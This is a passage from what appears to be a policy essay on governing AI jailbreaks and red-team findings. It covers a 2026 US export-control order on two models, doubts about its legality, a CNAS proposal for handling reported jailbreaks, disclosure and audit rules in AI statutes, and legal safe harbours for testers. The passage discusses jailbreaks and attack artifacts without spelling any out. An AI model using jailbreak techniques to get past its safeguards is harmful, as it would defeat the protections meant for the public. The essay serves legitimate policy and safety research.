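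The licence requirement applied to two named models. It did not restrict Amazon's report or the technique the report described, so anyone who knew the technique could keep sharing it. The other models that Anthropic and the open letter's signatories considered capable of the same work stayed online.

Withdrawing the target model is still an effective way to stop a jailbreak. It works within hours, doesn't require a register of who holds the attack, and protects against people who found the attack independently. But it took the model away from every legitimate user, and it would not have worked on an open-weight model.

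Commerce's power to issue the order is doubtful. The letter relied on one provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that requires licences for items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. The law firm also notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them the code, was not an export. A bill to extend Commerce's authority to remote access was still before Congress.

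Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for treating access to a model as an export, which is that a foreign company could send the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. It finds this argument weak because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the rules don't treat showing someone the program as releasing its source code. A company with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

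In the same essay, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. On that theory, a red team that e-mailed a transcript containing such an answer to a foreign colleague could be exporting controlled technology, but it might not need a licence to send the jailbreak that produced the answer.

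Commerce lifted the controls subject to conditions. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The letter set no criteria for reimposing it and offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal.

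Anthropic's own, more specific list of commitments commits the company to notifying the government of significant jailbreaks, letting officials test the safeguards it builds in response, and joining a vulnerability clearinghouse that the June 2 order set up. A private settlement with one company therefore created a duty to give the government attack findings, without any public rule on how the government must protect those findings.

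### A standing process for jailbreaks

CNAS published its proposal four days before the controls ended. It was meant to replace improvised government decisions. Under the proposal, CAISI and the NSA would receive reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models, and meet developers every month to judge whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

The mildest response to a jailbreak would be to block that one technique. For a stronger response, the developer could improve its safeguards generally, restrict the model to users who prove their identity, or withdraw it from the public. The government could also reduce the damage, for example by helping likely targets of a cyberattack secure their systems.

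If this process had existed in June, the test on other companies' models would have come before the order. Anthropic ran that test afterwards, and its results suggest that a milder response would have been enough. But CNAS is clear that the process would inform the government's decisions but not determine them. Officials who distrusted a company could still choose the harshest option. The proposal includes no deadline or appeal for the company, though a statute could add both.

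### What AI statutes require

The new AI laws mostly regulate companies' safety plans and reports, and they affect attack artifacts only indirectly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer can therefore comply without publishing any working attack prompts. But the company makes the redactions itself, and readers may be unable to tell whether it removed a detail because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

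SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so the theft of an attack model would not by itself trigger a report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports, but it gives developers 72 hours to report, while California usually gives them 15 days.

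Illinois goes further on checking. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To check whether a company guards its attack models properly, an auditor needs to see the access logs and storage arrangements, but seldom the attacks. Verifying a claimed failure rate does require the attacks, or the chance to run them on the company's own computers. This second kind of audit is much more informative, but it means one more organisation could leak the material.

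The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is the most explicit about outsiders. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send full reports on their riskiest models to the EU's AI Office, and any version they publish may leave out details that would undermine their safeguards. Unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, signatories must give suitable independent evaluators free access for research, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, which are a kind of attack artifact.

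*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which has become law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could inspect an attack model without the company having to send out a copy.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a model without the developer's permission risk a lawsuit, prosecution or, much more often, a closed account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue over good-faith research or suspend the accounts of people doing it. Independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics.

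Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers testing for security flaws, so it is less clear how it applies to someone who tests whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice. It also doesn't stop companies from suing. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI red teaming from the law against bypassing digital locks, partly because the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' terms of service and account bans.

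The EU code also includes a safe harbour. Signatories agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who respect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may delay publication by at most 30 working days, unless publishing would materially increase a serious risk. This is far more generous than the bounty agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised, which have no end date. However, the exception would probably cover a universal jailbreak for weapons, the case researchers and companies disagree about most.

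A company can waive only its own legal claims, so it can't permit a tester to create material that is illegal for everyone. Sexual images of children are the clearest example. Until recently, a British developer risked committing a crime if it tested whether its image generator would produce them.

In November 2025, the UK government introduced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect the testers' wellbeing. The approach combines a legal defence with a named list of testers and conditions on how they work, which is more than any of the hacking-tool laws offers.

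Governments could use the same design for correct answers about weapons, since it may also be illegal for a tester to keep transcripts containing them. The design would suit large developers and established institutes well. An independent researcher who found a dangerous jailbreak by accident would not be on the list, and would need the protection before there was time to apply for it.
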